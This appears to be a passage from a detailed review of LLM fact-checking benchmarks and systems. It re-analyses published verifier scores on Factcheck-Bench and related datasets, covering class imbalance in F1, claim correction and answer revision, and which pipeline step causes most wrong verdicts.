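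| Verifier | Evidence | Recall, true | Recall, false | Precision, true | Precision, false | F1, true | F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Always "true" | None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Always "false" | None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
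| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Web | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Web | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity.ai | Web | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Factcheck-GPT | Web | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The LLaMA and GPT-3.5 verifiers have an F1 of 0.41 to 0.47 on false claims, not far above the 0.33 of a program that labels every claim false. On true claims, no checker matches the F1 of 0.88 that a program gets by labeling every claim true, so a high score on true claims is weak evidence that a checker is good.

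Both language models scored about five points higher on false claims with web evidence than with Wikipedia, almost entirely because they wrongly rejected fewer true claims. With web pages, LLaMA accepted 80% of the true claims, up from 74% with Wikipedia, and caught the same share of false ones. GPT-3.5 accepted 74% of the true claims, up from 67%, and caught 62% of the false ones, up from 60%. Wikipedia's limited coverage could explain this, if the models reject claims they can't confirm.

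According to *OpenFactCheck*, the Wikipedia rows use FActScore's method and the web rows use FacTool's. Some of the five points could come from different prompts or search programs rather than from the source of the evidence.

*OpenFactCheck* lists the same scores, to the second decimal in every row, so the two papers almost certainly report one set of results rather than a repeat of the experiment. *Factcheck-Bench* calls the LLaMA model only "Inst-LLAMA", while *OpenFactCheck* names it as the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, which Meta released in April 2024. It is unclear which LLaMA model produced the scores.

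### Missed errors and false alarms

Wang and colleagues base their conclusion about false claims on F1, which is lower for false claims than for true ones with every checker. A checker can have a low F1 on false claims because it misses them or because it wrongly flags true claims as false. Recall on each kind of claim shows how often a checker makes each error.

The LLaMA verifier catches only 56% of false claims but accepts 74% to 80% of true ones. GPT-3.5 has the same problem to a lesser degree. Perplexity.ai does slightly better on false claims (76%) than on true ones (73%), and Factcheck-GPT does clearly better on false claims (80% against 71%).

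At these rates, Factcheck-GPT would catch about 127 of the benchmark's 159 false claims and reject about 137 of its 472 true ones. More than half of the claims it rejected would be true. For its precision to reach 0.80 as well, at the same recall, it could reject only about 32 true claims.

Some of these false alarms probably come from matching claims to evidence too strictly. Xie and colleagues found examples of this in their own checker, FIRE, on other datasets. In one case, a model called a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" false because the evidence mentioned only the "Word-Cross Puzzle". Other false alarms likely come from true claims that lack good evidence, especially since the benchmark's selection method favoured such claims.

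Factcheck-GPT leans towards rejecting claims on some datasets but not on others. *OpenFactCheck* also tested it on two other sets of ChatGPT answers. It caught 63% of the false claims and accepted 88% of the true ones on FacTool-QA, but caught only 44% of the false claims and accepted 87% of the true ones on FELM-WK. The conclusion of Wang and colleagues is therefore correct for Factcheck-GPT on these two datasets. Whether a checker mainly misses errors or raises false alarms depends on the claims as well as the checker.

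### How rare errors lower the score

Even a checker that is equally good at both kinds of claim gets a lower F1 for the rarer kind. To see why, let p be the prevalence (the share of claims that are false), r the recall on false claims and s the recall on true claims. Out of N claims, pN are false, and the checker catches rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N claims are true, and it wrongly flags a share of 1 − s. Its precision on false claims is therefore

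precision = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

As p falls, the correct alarms in the numerator become fewer and the false alarms become more numerous, although r and s have not changed. Combining this precision with the recall r gives

false-claim F1 = 2rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p) + p)

Suppose that a checker labels 80% of both groups correctly, so that r = s = 0.80.

| Share of false claims | Precision on false claims | False-claim F1 | True-claim F1 |
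|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 28% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 19% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

At 19%, the two F1 scores differ by 0.26 even though neither kind of claim is harder for this checker. The gap is 0.30 for Perplexity.ai and 0.16 for Factcheck-GPT, so rarity alone can account for most or all of it, although wrong labels in the benchmark may also contribute. The gap is 0.38 for LLaMA with Wikipedia, partly because that system has low recall on false claims.

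### Factcheck-GPT's lead over Perplexity.ai

The formula also works backwards. Given a checker's published precision and recall, one can solve for the share of false claims in its test set:

p / (1 − p) = precision × (1 − s) / (r × (1 − precision))

The result is between 0.19 and 0.20 for random guessing, Perplexity.ai and the four language-model rows. This agrees with the precision of "always false", which equals the prevalence. For Factcheck-GPT, the result is 0.28. Rounding in the published figures could change this to 0.27 or 0.29, but not to 0.20. A separate calculation from its precision on true claims also gives 0.28, so a misprint in a single number is unlikely to explain the difference.

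Factcheck-GPT's row appears to come from a test set with more false claims than the others had. Wang and colleagues do not mention a difference. One possible reason is that the 30 claims the annotators could not settle were counted as false. That would give the benchmark 189 false claims out of 661, or 28.6%, which fits. The paper's worked example treats a claim about Canada's Walk of Fame this way, labelling it "false" even though it has no relevant evidence. Alternatively, Factcheck-GPT may have run on only some of the claims.

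The other rows are puzzling too, because 159 false claims are 24% of the 661 check-worthy claims and 25% of the 631 labelled true or false, not 19%. Those tests may have used an earlier version of the labels. The same figures appear in an earlier version of the paper, so the mismatch did not arise in the final editing. These inferences rest on rounded numbers, and only the claim-by-claim results could confirm them.

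A fairer comparison keeps each checker's two recall values and recalculates its F1 for the same 631 claims, 159 of them false:

| Verifier | Published false-claim F1 | Implied share of false claims | F1 recalculated for 159 false claims in 631 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA, Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, web | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
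| LLaMA, web | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Factcheck-GPT's lead over Perplexity.ai shrinks from ten points to one. The recalculation assumes that a checker's recall stays the same on the new set of claims, which may not be quite true. If Factcheck-GPT's 80% recall includes the 30 unsettled claims and it flagged all of them, its recall on the 159 definitely false claims would be about 76% and its F1 about 0.58. If it flagged only half of the unsettled claims, its F1 would be 0.63.

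The remaining difference between the two systems is smaller than the sampling error. With 159 false and 472 true claims, an F1 of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.04 if the claims are independent. The real margin is wider because many claims come from the same answers. The benchmark can't show which of the two systems is better, but both probably did better than the LLaMA and GPT-3.5 verifiers.

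### FIRE's search-or-answer loop

FIRE, the checker built by Xie and colleagues, combines searching and judging. It first shows the model the claim with no evidence. If the model is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise, it writes a search query. FIRE adds the snippets from Google to the evidence and gives the model the same choice again. After a fixed number of searches, the model has to give a verdict using the evidence it has.

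The idea is that many claims need no search, and that a second query is better if the model writes it after reading the results of the first. Earlier checkers such as FacTool generated all their queries in advance. In Xie and colleagues' system, the model kept generating nearly the same query, even when told to look for something new, so they stopped the loop early when consecutive queries or results were too similar.

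They ran FIRE with nine language models on the 631 claims labeled true or false. The costs below cover model and search charges, plus graphics processor rental for the two open models (LLaMA and Mistral).

| Model in FIRE | Recall, true | Recall, false | Precision, false | False-claim F1 | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | $146.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.69 | $14.84 |
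| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 | $0.63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.67 | $50.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 | $11.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 | $1.41 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 | $21.19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.57 | $6.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.50 | $3.06 |

(Applied to these nine rows, the formula for the share of false claims gives about 0.25 every time, which is correct. It evidently works well on rounded figures, and this makes the 0.28 for Factcheck-GPT harder to dismiss.)

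All nine models are from 2024 or earlier. The two with the best F1 scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview (the first of OpenAI's reasoning models), make different mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would catch about 16 more false claims than o1-preview but would reject about 33 more true ones. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is and who has to deal with the false alarms. False alarms would matter more in ordinary chatbot answers. If only 5% of claims were false, about one in five of the claims o1-preview flagged would actually be false.

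Xie and colleagues recommend GPT-4o-mini, which scores within two points of o1-preview, a difference well within the sampling error. They describe it as 766 times cheaper, but that figure leaves out the cost of searching. With searches included, it is about 230 times cheaper, which is still a very good reason to choose the small model.

### How far to trust FIRE's scores

FIRE would probably score a little lower on new claims, because Xie and colleagues used Factcheck-Bench to choose its settings. The variants they tried with GPT-4o-mini all had F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.68. They kept the one that scored 0.68, which stops after two similar queries or results in a row. It also cut the search cost from 44 to 29 cents, which is a more convincing advantage than its one-point gain in F1.

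Some settings that Xie and colleagues tried and rejected caused more false alarms. When they forced the model to search at least twice, its recall on false claims rose from 0.74 to 0.77, but its recall on true claims fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The model caught about five more false claims and wrongly rejected about 24 more true ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that extra searches bring in noise. A prompt that told the model to be less strict and more open-minded also lowered its recall on true claims, to 0.81.

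They then compared FIRE with other checkers on three datasets not used in the tuning. The table below gives the F1 scores for false claims, with GPT-4o as the model in every system. The last row gives the scores of a program that calls everything false, calculated from the published numbers of true and false items.

| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
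| Factcheck-GPT | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Always "false" | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

FIRE and SAFE did about equally well, and both beat Factcheck-GPT. On FacTool-QA, where the share of false claims is close to that in Factcheck-Bench, FIRE and Factcheck-GPT each caught 71% of the false claims. FIRE scored higher only because it accepted more of the true claims, 88% compared with 79%. FIRE's main advantage over the others is that it costs less. With GPT-4o-mini, it spent on average 7.6 times less on the language model and 16.5 times less on searches.

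The FELM-WK results are less encouraging, because none of the checkers is clearly better at finding errors than a program that flags every claim as false. The paper by Xie and colleagues obscures this by giving that program an F1 of only 0.44, a figure that fits a larger version of FELM-WK in which 28% of the items are false. The checkers ran on 184 items, of which 85 (46%) are false, so comparing their F1 scores with 0.44 can make them look much better than they are.

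Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE without searches on the same three datasets. With GPT-4o, its false-claim F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on FacTool-QA but rose by 0.02 or 0.03 on the other two. A good verdict score can therefore depend more on what the model remembers than on how well it reads evidence. This test would have been useful on Factcheck-Bench, where many claims concern little-known facts, but they did not report it for that dataset.

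### Whether the model knows when to search

FIRE saves money only if a model's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. Xie and colleagues noticed that the models were sometimes overconfident, and writing out their reasoning made them more confident. On BingCheck, GPT-4o-mini settled most claims without a search when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when it could not.

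In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-reported confidence and found it consistently too high. They propose two other signals. The first is the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the words "true" and "false". For the second, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and another program measures how much the two explanations contradict each other. For example, a model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia will mention it both times, even if the claim names Sydney.

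Their checker, PCC, answers directly only if both signals are strong. If both are weak, it searches at length over several rounds, and in mixed cases it searches more narrowly for the disputed or missing fact. On SciFact, the benchmark of scientific claims, these signals roughly halved the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy, from 24 to 13 percentage points.

PCC also gave better verdicts than FIRE. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the false-claim F1 on SciFact was 0.65 for PCC and 0.54 for FIRE. The gain was only three points each on FELM-WK and HoVER, whose claims require combining several facts. Better confidence estimates seem to help, but how much varies a lot between datasets.

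### Results from newer models

Neither PCC nor OpenFC, the search model that Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained, has a published score on Factcheck-Bench. The tests of OpenFC used six other datasets and included two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 averaged 65% accuracy on those datasets with search tools and 56% without them. Most of the datasets have three or four possible verdicts, so these averages are a poor guide to how well GPT-5.4 would do on Factcheck-Bench, where claims are labeled only true or false. The 2026 scores on the benchmark's claim-passage pairs measure only how well models judge whether one given passage supports a claim, so they don't show how well models decide whether the claim is true.

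The most recent verdict result on Factcheck-Bench is from *DeepFact* in 2026, whose checker agreed with the original labels on 82% of 200 sampled claims. Two years earlier, FIRE with o1-preview agreed with them on about 83% of the 631 claims, as calculated from the published recall values. Given the label errors that Huang and colleagues found, the original labels may no longer be accurate enough to show an improvement in checkers.

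## Correcting false claims and rewriting the answer

When a checker finds a false claim, it can delete or correct the claim and then rewrite the answer. Rewriting is difficult, and even the final text of the worked example in *Factcheck-Bench* still contains two false claims.

### The editing rules

Annotators can correct a claim in three ways. They can delete all of it, as they did with the claim that Donald Trump was the second black president. They can replace the wrong part, such as the number of years that Elizabeth II was head of state. Or they can delete only the wrong part. Under the guidelines, they change as little as possible and add information from the evidence only if it fixes the error.

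The annotators then merge all the statements, checked or not, and remove repetition. In the Canada example, two of the edited claims name Charles III as the monarch, and the rewritten answer needs to mention him only once.

Wang and colleagues prefer to correct claims one at a time, with small edits, because systems that revise a whole text at once tend to lose its style and can add new errors. However, their only automatic test of this stage has a model revise the whole answer, and they publish no score for how well a model corrects single claims.

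### How much the annotators changed

For the 61 answers with errors, Wang and colleagues compared the original text with the annotators' final version. The normalised edit distance was 0.354 and the word overlap 0.715, so the annotators changed roughly a third of the text. BERTScore, which matches words by meaning and gives 1 for a perfect match, was 0.955, so the two versions were still very close in meaning. Annotators deleted only 16 sentences, about 5% of the total. Twelve of these were completely made up, and four lacked evidence.

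The paper concludes that the core of ChatGPT's answers is mostly correct and that the mistakes are in the details. From the figures, the typical error seems to be short, such as a wrong name, date or number, but a short error can still be serious. For example, when ChatGPT named William O. Douglas as the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, it got only one name wrong, but that name was the whole answer.

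### Four machine revisions

In the 2023 revision test, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 received each faulty answer with the annotators' list of correct claims and had to fix the errors while keeping the style. Each model did this once with the original question in the prompt and once without it. Because people supplied the correct claims, mistakes in automated searching or judging could not affect the result.

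Six raters compared the four revisions without knowing which model had written them. The criteria, in order of importance, were factual correctness, preserving the original style, and fluency. Raters could choose more than one revision if several were identical, and they gave 66 preferences for the 61 answers. Most answers apparently had only one rater, so the test can't measure how often raters would agree.

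The table also includes the unchanged answer and the human revision as reference points. Their scores either come from a separate comparison of the two or follow from the definitions of the measures.

| Version | Edit distance from original | Word overlap with original | BERTScore with human revision | Sentence similarity to human revision | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.912 | – |
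| ChatGPT, no question | 0.207 | 0.864 | 0.953 | 0.937 | 10 |
| GPT-4, no question | 0.275 | 0.789 | 0.954 | 0.931 | 28 |
| ChatGPT, with question | 0.222 | 0.853 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 13 |
| GPT-4, with question | 0.286 | 0.776 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 15 |
| Human revision | 0.354 | 0.715 | 1 | 1 | – |

Raters preferred GPT-4's revisions to ChatGPT's by 43 to 23. If the models were equally good and the preferences independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Raters also preferred revisions made without the question, by 38 to 28, but this could easily be chance. That preference comes entirely from GPT-4, since ChatGPT did slightly better with the question.

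Raters chose the best of four revisions, but the best one could still contain errors. Wang and colleagues do not report how many revisions were free of errors.

### Why similarity is a poor measure

The automatic measures mostly favoured ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these measures are ineffective for judging revisions. The unchanged answers still contain all their errors, yet they score perfectly on edit distance and word overlap, and their BERTScore is as good as that of the machine revisions. The human revision scores worst on edit distance.

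BERTScore fails here because a revised answer is mostly the same as the original. The average answer has 73 words, so a wrong name or year barely changes the score. The sentence similarity measure does rate the unchanged answers lowest, but among the machine revisions it gives the lowest score to those GPT-4 wrote without seeing the question, which the raters liked best.

A small edit can even introduce an error. In the Douglas example, ChatGPT changed the name in the first sentence to William J. Brennan Jr. but left the next sentence, which begins "He was born on October 16, 1898", almost untouched. The revised answer therefore gives Brennan the birth date of Douglas and a retirement date of 1975. The annotators' version is much better, though it changes far more of the text by keeping only the sentence that names Brennan.

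Similarity to the original is a useful measure when the original is known to be correct, because a good corrector should then leave it alone. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *FactCorrector*, on 100 true claims for which the evidence conflicted. According to an automatic judge, their system preserved the meaning of 60% to 87% of the claims, depending on the language model, compared with only 17% to 30% when the models rewrote the claims from memory.

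### The rewritten answer about Canada

Four of the seven claims checked in the Canada example were false. The rewritten answer corrects two of them by naming King Charles III as the current monarch and changing Elizabeth II's time as head of state from 20 years to 70. The other two, that Canada is a republic and that Elizabeth II is in Canada's Walk of Fame, are marked for deletion, but the rewritten answer still mentions "the Republic of Canada" and includes her in the Walk of Fame.

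This may just be a mistake in the illustration, but it is easy to make when editing claim by claim. The claim that Canada is a republic comes from a sentence that is otherwise true, so the editor has to find the words "the Republic of" and delete only those. Marking the claim "delete" in a list does not show where those words are.

Deleting the Walk of Fame claim causes a different problem. The original sentence adds "among many other prominent people" in brackets. The annotators judged this remark not worth checking, so under the merging rule it should stay, but it has nothing to refer to without the claim about the queen. The labels do not record that the remark depends on the claim, which the editor needs to know.

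### When one claim depends on another

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may need to be replaced entirely if its first claim is false. For example, one answer begins with the claim that there have been only four female US presidents, so their average height is hard to determine, and then lists the four. Once the first claim is corrected, a small edit can't fix the list, and the remark about height makes no sense. The best revision is probably one new sentence, although changes should be minimal under the guidelines.

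In a procedure such as a recipe, the dependence is in the order of the steps, which the benchmark does not cover.

For mathematical reasoning, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, propose a standard that takes dependence into account. A sequence of claims y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if

for every i, yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and accepted background knowledge

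A true claim can fail if the step before it is deleted. In one example, an older filter removed the incorrect steps from a solution, but also a correct step that the next one relied on.

Their own method has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. It uses solutions with known labels to set how strict the filter must be for a chosen share of outputs to be free of errors. On maths problems, 90% of filtered outputs met the standard while the method kept at least 80% of the original claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same kind of graph to scientific text that a model itself corrects.

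A graph like this could remove the list of female presidents along with the claim it depends on. But the filter only deletes, so it could not add that the king of Canada is Charles III. It would also need a different definition of dependence for recipes, because adding flour does not follow logically from beating eggs.

### Measuring corrections by checking the facts again

Evaluators can also check the facts in the revised text instead of measuring similarity. *FRED* (2025), a study of errors in financial text, scores each fact in an edited passage against a reference document. GPT-4.1 mini made large improvements on one general dataset but hardly any on financial data, probably because it reasoned poorly with numbers.

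Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also count supported facts. Their system, FactCorrector, splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence and estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A language model then rewrites the answer using the doubtful claims and the related evidence. The system keeps the new version only if the share of supported claims has risen, and it can repeat the process. The table shows this share for 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum. About half of the answers had errors added on purpose.

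| Language model | Original answer | Rewritten from memory | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

These gains are probably overstated, because the same program finds the errors, selects which revisions to keep, and scores the results. A system can also raise the share of supported claims by deleting anything doubtful. For three of the four models, rewriting from memory with no search did almost as well.

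The human evaluation, which covered 30 answers with an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, was less favorable. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones, and another 27.7% were not preserved at all. That works out to about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. The published figures do not show how many of the lost claims became false and how many only disappeared.

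Correction is even riskier when an answer has few errors. On history answers that already had about 89% of their claims supported, FactCorrector made almost no difference, while several other methods made the answers worse. The largest drop came when gpt-oss-120b rewrote the answers from memory. The average relative change was −0.49, which would lower a score of 0.89 to about 0.54.

### Correct claims that become errors

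Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, followed individual claims through correction. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against the European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search settings and reviewed every claim that failed the first check.

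Many of the failed claims were correct. The table shows what happened to the 59 real errors and to 75 claims that agreed with the guidelines but failed the check anyway. (Another 26 claims followed other sources or other versions of the guidelines.)

| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the checker accepted it | 8 | 17 |
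| Made wrong by the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

For every five errors the system corrected, it turned about two correct claims into errors. Of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers, correction had introduced 17 (35%). The checker flagged nothing at the end of 85% to 95% of runs, depending on the search setting, but a claim can go unflagged because it has become vague or is wrong in a way the checker misses.

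Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims found five that were wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% after adjusting for how the claims were chosen. That rate implies about 450 errors across all the accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

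Editing a claim only when a second model also flags it would prevent some of the harm. GPT-5.4, as the second checker, would not have flagged the claim in 20 of the 44 cases where correction did harm. But it also failed to flag 50 of the 284 cases where the first checker had flagged a real error, so this rule would leave more errors uncorrected.

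## Which step causes most wrong verdicts

Nobody seems to have shown which step causes most of the wrong verdicts on Factcheck-Bench. Wang and colleagues tested each step separately, and a step that does badly on its own can still cause few wrong verdicts. Studies from 2026 on other datasets come closer to an answer, but some attribute the errors to finding evidence and others to judging it. Their results depend heavily on how hard the evidence was to find.

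### Three ways to assign blame

Researchers can look for the weak step in three ways:

- Testing each step alone: they give one step correct input, often prepared by people, and compare its output with the human label.
- Gold substitution: they run the whole checker, then replace one step's output with the human ("gold") label and run the remaining steps again. The improvement in the final verdicts shows how much that step was costing.
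- Tracing: they follow each wrong verdict back to the earliest step that went wrong.

These methods can give different answers even for a simple checker. Suppose a checker looks for evidence on 100 claims and finds good passages for 75 of them. Its verdicts on the other 25 are always wrong. For each of the 75, it reads five passages, judges each one correctly 70% of the time, and takes the majority judgment. When each step is tested alone, reading is the weaker one, scoring 70% against 75% for the search.

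But the majority vote corrects many of the misreadings. If the errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so misreading causes wrong verdicts on only about 12 of the 75 claims that have good evidence, while the search causes another 25. Tracing the errors would therefore lead back to the search for 25 of about 37 wrong verdicts, although the search had the better score.

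Gold substitution gives slightly different numbers from tracing. Perfect reading would reduce the number of wrong verdicts from 37 to 25, and perfect search would reduce it to about 16. These reductions of 12 and 21 add up to 33 rather than 37 because about four claims would fail at both steps, so fixing only one step would not correct their verdicts. Tracing attributes these four errors to search only because search comes first.

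In Factcheck-Bench, too, ChatGPT would have discarded few false claims at the step where it scored lowest. Its macro-F1 for classifying claims by check-worthiness was 0.32, but it would have discarded only 33 of the 661 check-worthy claims, about eight of them false if the dataset's average applies. The verifier based on the same model, using web evidence, missed 38% of the false claims, or about 60 of 159.

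### The step results side by side

Wang and colleagues call their experiments a "unit test", the software term for testing one part of a program by itself. They published no results from gold substitution or tracing. The table shows their main result for each step, published in 2024, and the score a program would get by always giving the same answer.

| Step | Unit | Method | Result | Same answer every time |
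|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 277 sentences | ChatGPT | Same number of claims as the annotators for 76% | – |
| Decontextualization | – | – | No separate score | – |
| Check-worthiness | 678 claims | ChatGPT | Accuracy 0.93, macro-F1 0.32 | 0.98 and 0.33 |
| Evidence retrieval | 661 claims | Google and a re-ranker | Enough evidence for 66% | – |
| Stance | 3,305 passages | RoBERTa-large-mnli | Accuracy 0.61, macro-F1 0.51 | 0.62 and 0.26 |
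| Verdict | Claims | Factcheck-GPT | False-claim F1 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Editing single claims | – | – | No score | – |
| Revision | 61 answers | GPT-4 | 43 of 66 preferences | – |

These results can't reliably rank the steps, partly because the units differ. Each claim has five passages, so misreading one may leave the verdict unchanged, or may change it if that passage is the only one that matters. The balance of labels also differs between steps. Nearly all claims are check-worthy, about a quarter are false, and only one passage in 20 refutes its claim, so a model with the same error rates at every step would still get very different F1 scores.

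Later steps can also make up for some errors but not others. An irrelevant passage does no harm if the verifier ignores it, but no later step can restore a false claim that is missing from the list of claims to check. The verdict scores don't count these missing claims, because every checker in that test started from the annotators' claims.

### Verification or retrieval

Wang and colleagues conclude from the low stance and verdict scores that "verification remains challenging, especially when identifying false claims". The stance scores are fair evidence that the models in that test read single passages badly. However, the verdict scores measure searching and judging together, so a low score could come from poor searching, poor judging or both.

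Wang and colleagues also give reasons to blame retrieval. They list as a limitation that more than half of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and they call better evidence critical to accurate fact-checking.

A rough calculation from the published counts supports this second reading. A verifier that interpreted the benchmark's five passages perfectly, but used no other information, would have a false-claim F1 of about 0.70. Factcheck-GPT's F1, recalculated for the actual number of false claims, is 0.60. On these figures, retrieval would account for about 0.30 of the 0.40 gap between Factcheck-GPT and a perfect score, and judgement for the other 0.10. This is only a hint, because Factcheck-GPT ran its own searches and may have found better passages, and GPT-4 could also use information from its training. The calculation also counts every claim on which both steps would fail as a retrieval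 failure, as tracing does.

Factcheck-GPT's two kinds of error may have different causes. It rejected 29% of the true claims, and the benchmark's passages were insufficient for 26% of them. If these are mostly the same claims, poor evidence explains most of the wrong rejections, but the published tables do not show whether they are. Missing evidence is less likely to explain the 20% of false claims that it accepted, because a checker that rejects whatever it can't confirm should accept very few false claims. These errors probably come from misread evidence, errors in the model's stored knowledge or web pages that repeat the same mistake.

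### An experiment that the labels allow

Gold substitution could replace this guesswork, and Factcheck-Bench has most of the labels it would need. A researcher would keep the same language model throughout and run the checker on the 94 answers four times:

1. The checker does everything itself.
2. It starts from the annotators' list of check-worthy claims and does the rest itself.
3. It also receives evidence that the annotators considered sufficient.
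4. It also receives the annotators' stance labels and only has to weigh them.

The gain in verdict score from each run to the next would show how much is lost in preparing the claims, searching and reading, respectively. Published verdict scores correspond to the second run. Because the gains depend on the order of the substitutions, the researcher should also test replacing each step separately. A run without evidence would show how well the model can judge claims from its training alone.

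The first run produces a different list of claims from the others, so claim-level scores would not be comparable. The researcher could score sentences instead and count a sentence as false if it contains any false claim.

The third run is harder to arrange because the stored passages were sufficient for only 430 (347 true and 83 false) of the 631 claims labelled true or false. The annotators searched by hand for evidence on the other 201, but the published statistics count only the five automatically retrieved passages per claim. Someone might have to collect the hand-found evidence again.

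A simpler version needs no new evidence. The researcher would give the model the five stored passages for all 631 claims, then compare its error rate on the 430 claims that people could judge from those passages with its error rate on the other 201. Errors in the larger group would mostly be reading errors. A higher error rate in the smaller group would point to the search. The comparison should treat true and false claims separately, because false claims are more common in the smaller group. The test should cost little, since the cheapest FIRE run on these claims cost 63 cents.

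No published study appears to have done any of this. OpenFactCheck announced in 2024 that future updates would evaluate intermediate steps, but such results do not seem to have appeared for Factcheck-Bench. Other projects have used one layer of labels at a time. For example, FIRE was tuned on the verdicts and LLM-AggreFact uses the stance labels, so neither can show how an error at one step affects the next.

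### Gold evidence on other datasets

Another study, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, also used gold substitution for evidence, on four datasets. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same claims and prompt in each condition, along with either no evidence, passages found by TF-IDF, or evidence chosen by human annotators. TF-IDF is a simple search method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. The study also tested a checker modelled on FIRE that could ask for a second search.

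The claims came from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The table shows accuracy.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| TF-IDF search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| FIRE-style search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The researchers conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, because the same model scored 49 points higher on AVeriTeC with gold evidence than with TF-IDF passages. The result without evidence complicates this conclusion. Compared with the TF-IDF passages, the model gave 31 more correct verdicts with gold evidence and 27 more with no evidence, so gold evidence added only four to what the model could do from the claim alone. On ClimateCheck, the corresponding numbers are six, five and one.

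So most of the loss came from the harm that poor passages did. A better search would have avoided most of it, and so would a verifier that ignored useless passages. Poor passages don't always hurt. In the study's main test on AVeriTeC, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% without evidence and 71% with passages from BM25, which retrieved slightly less of the right evidence than TF-IDF. The samples differ, but evidence alone is unlikely to explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33 points lower than this older model.

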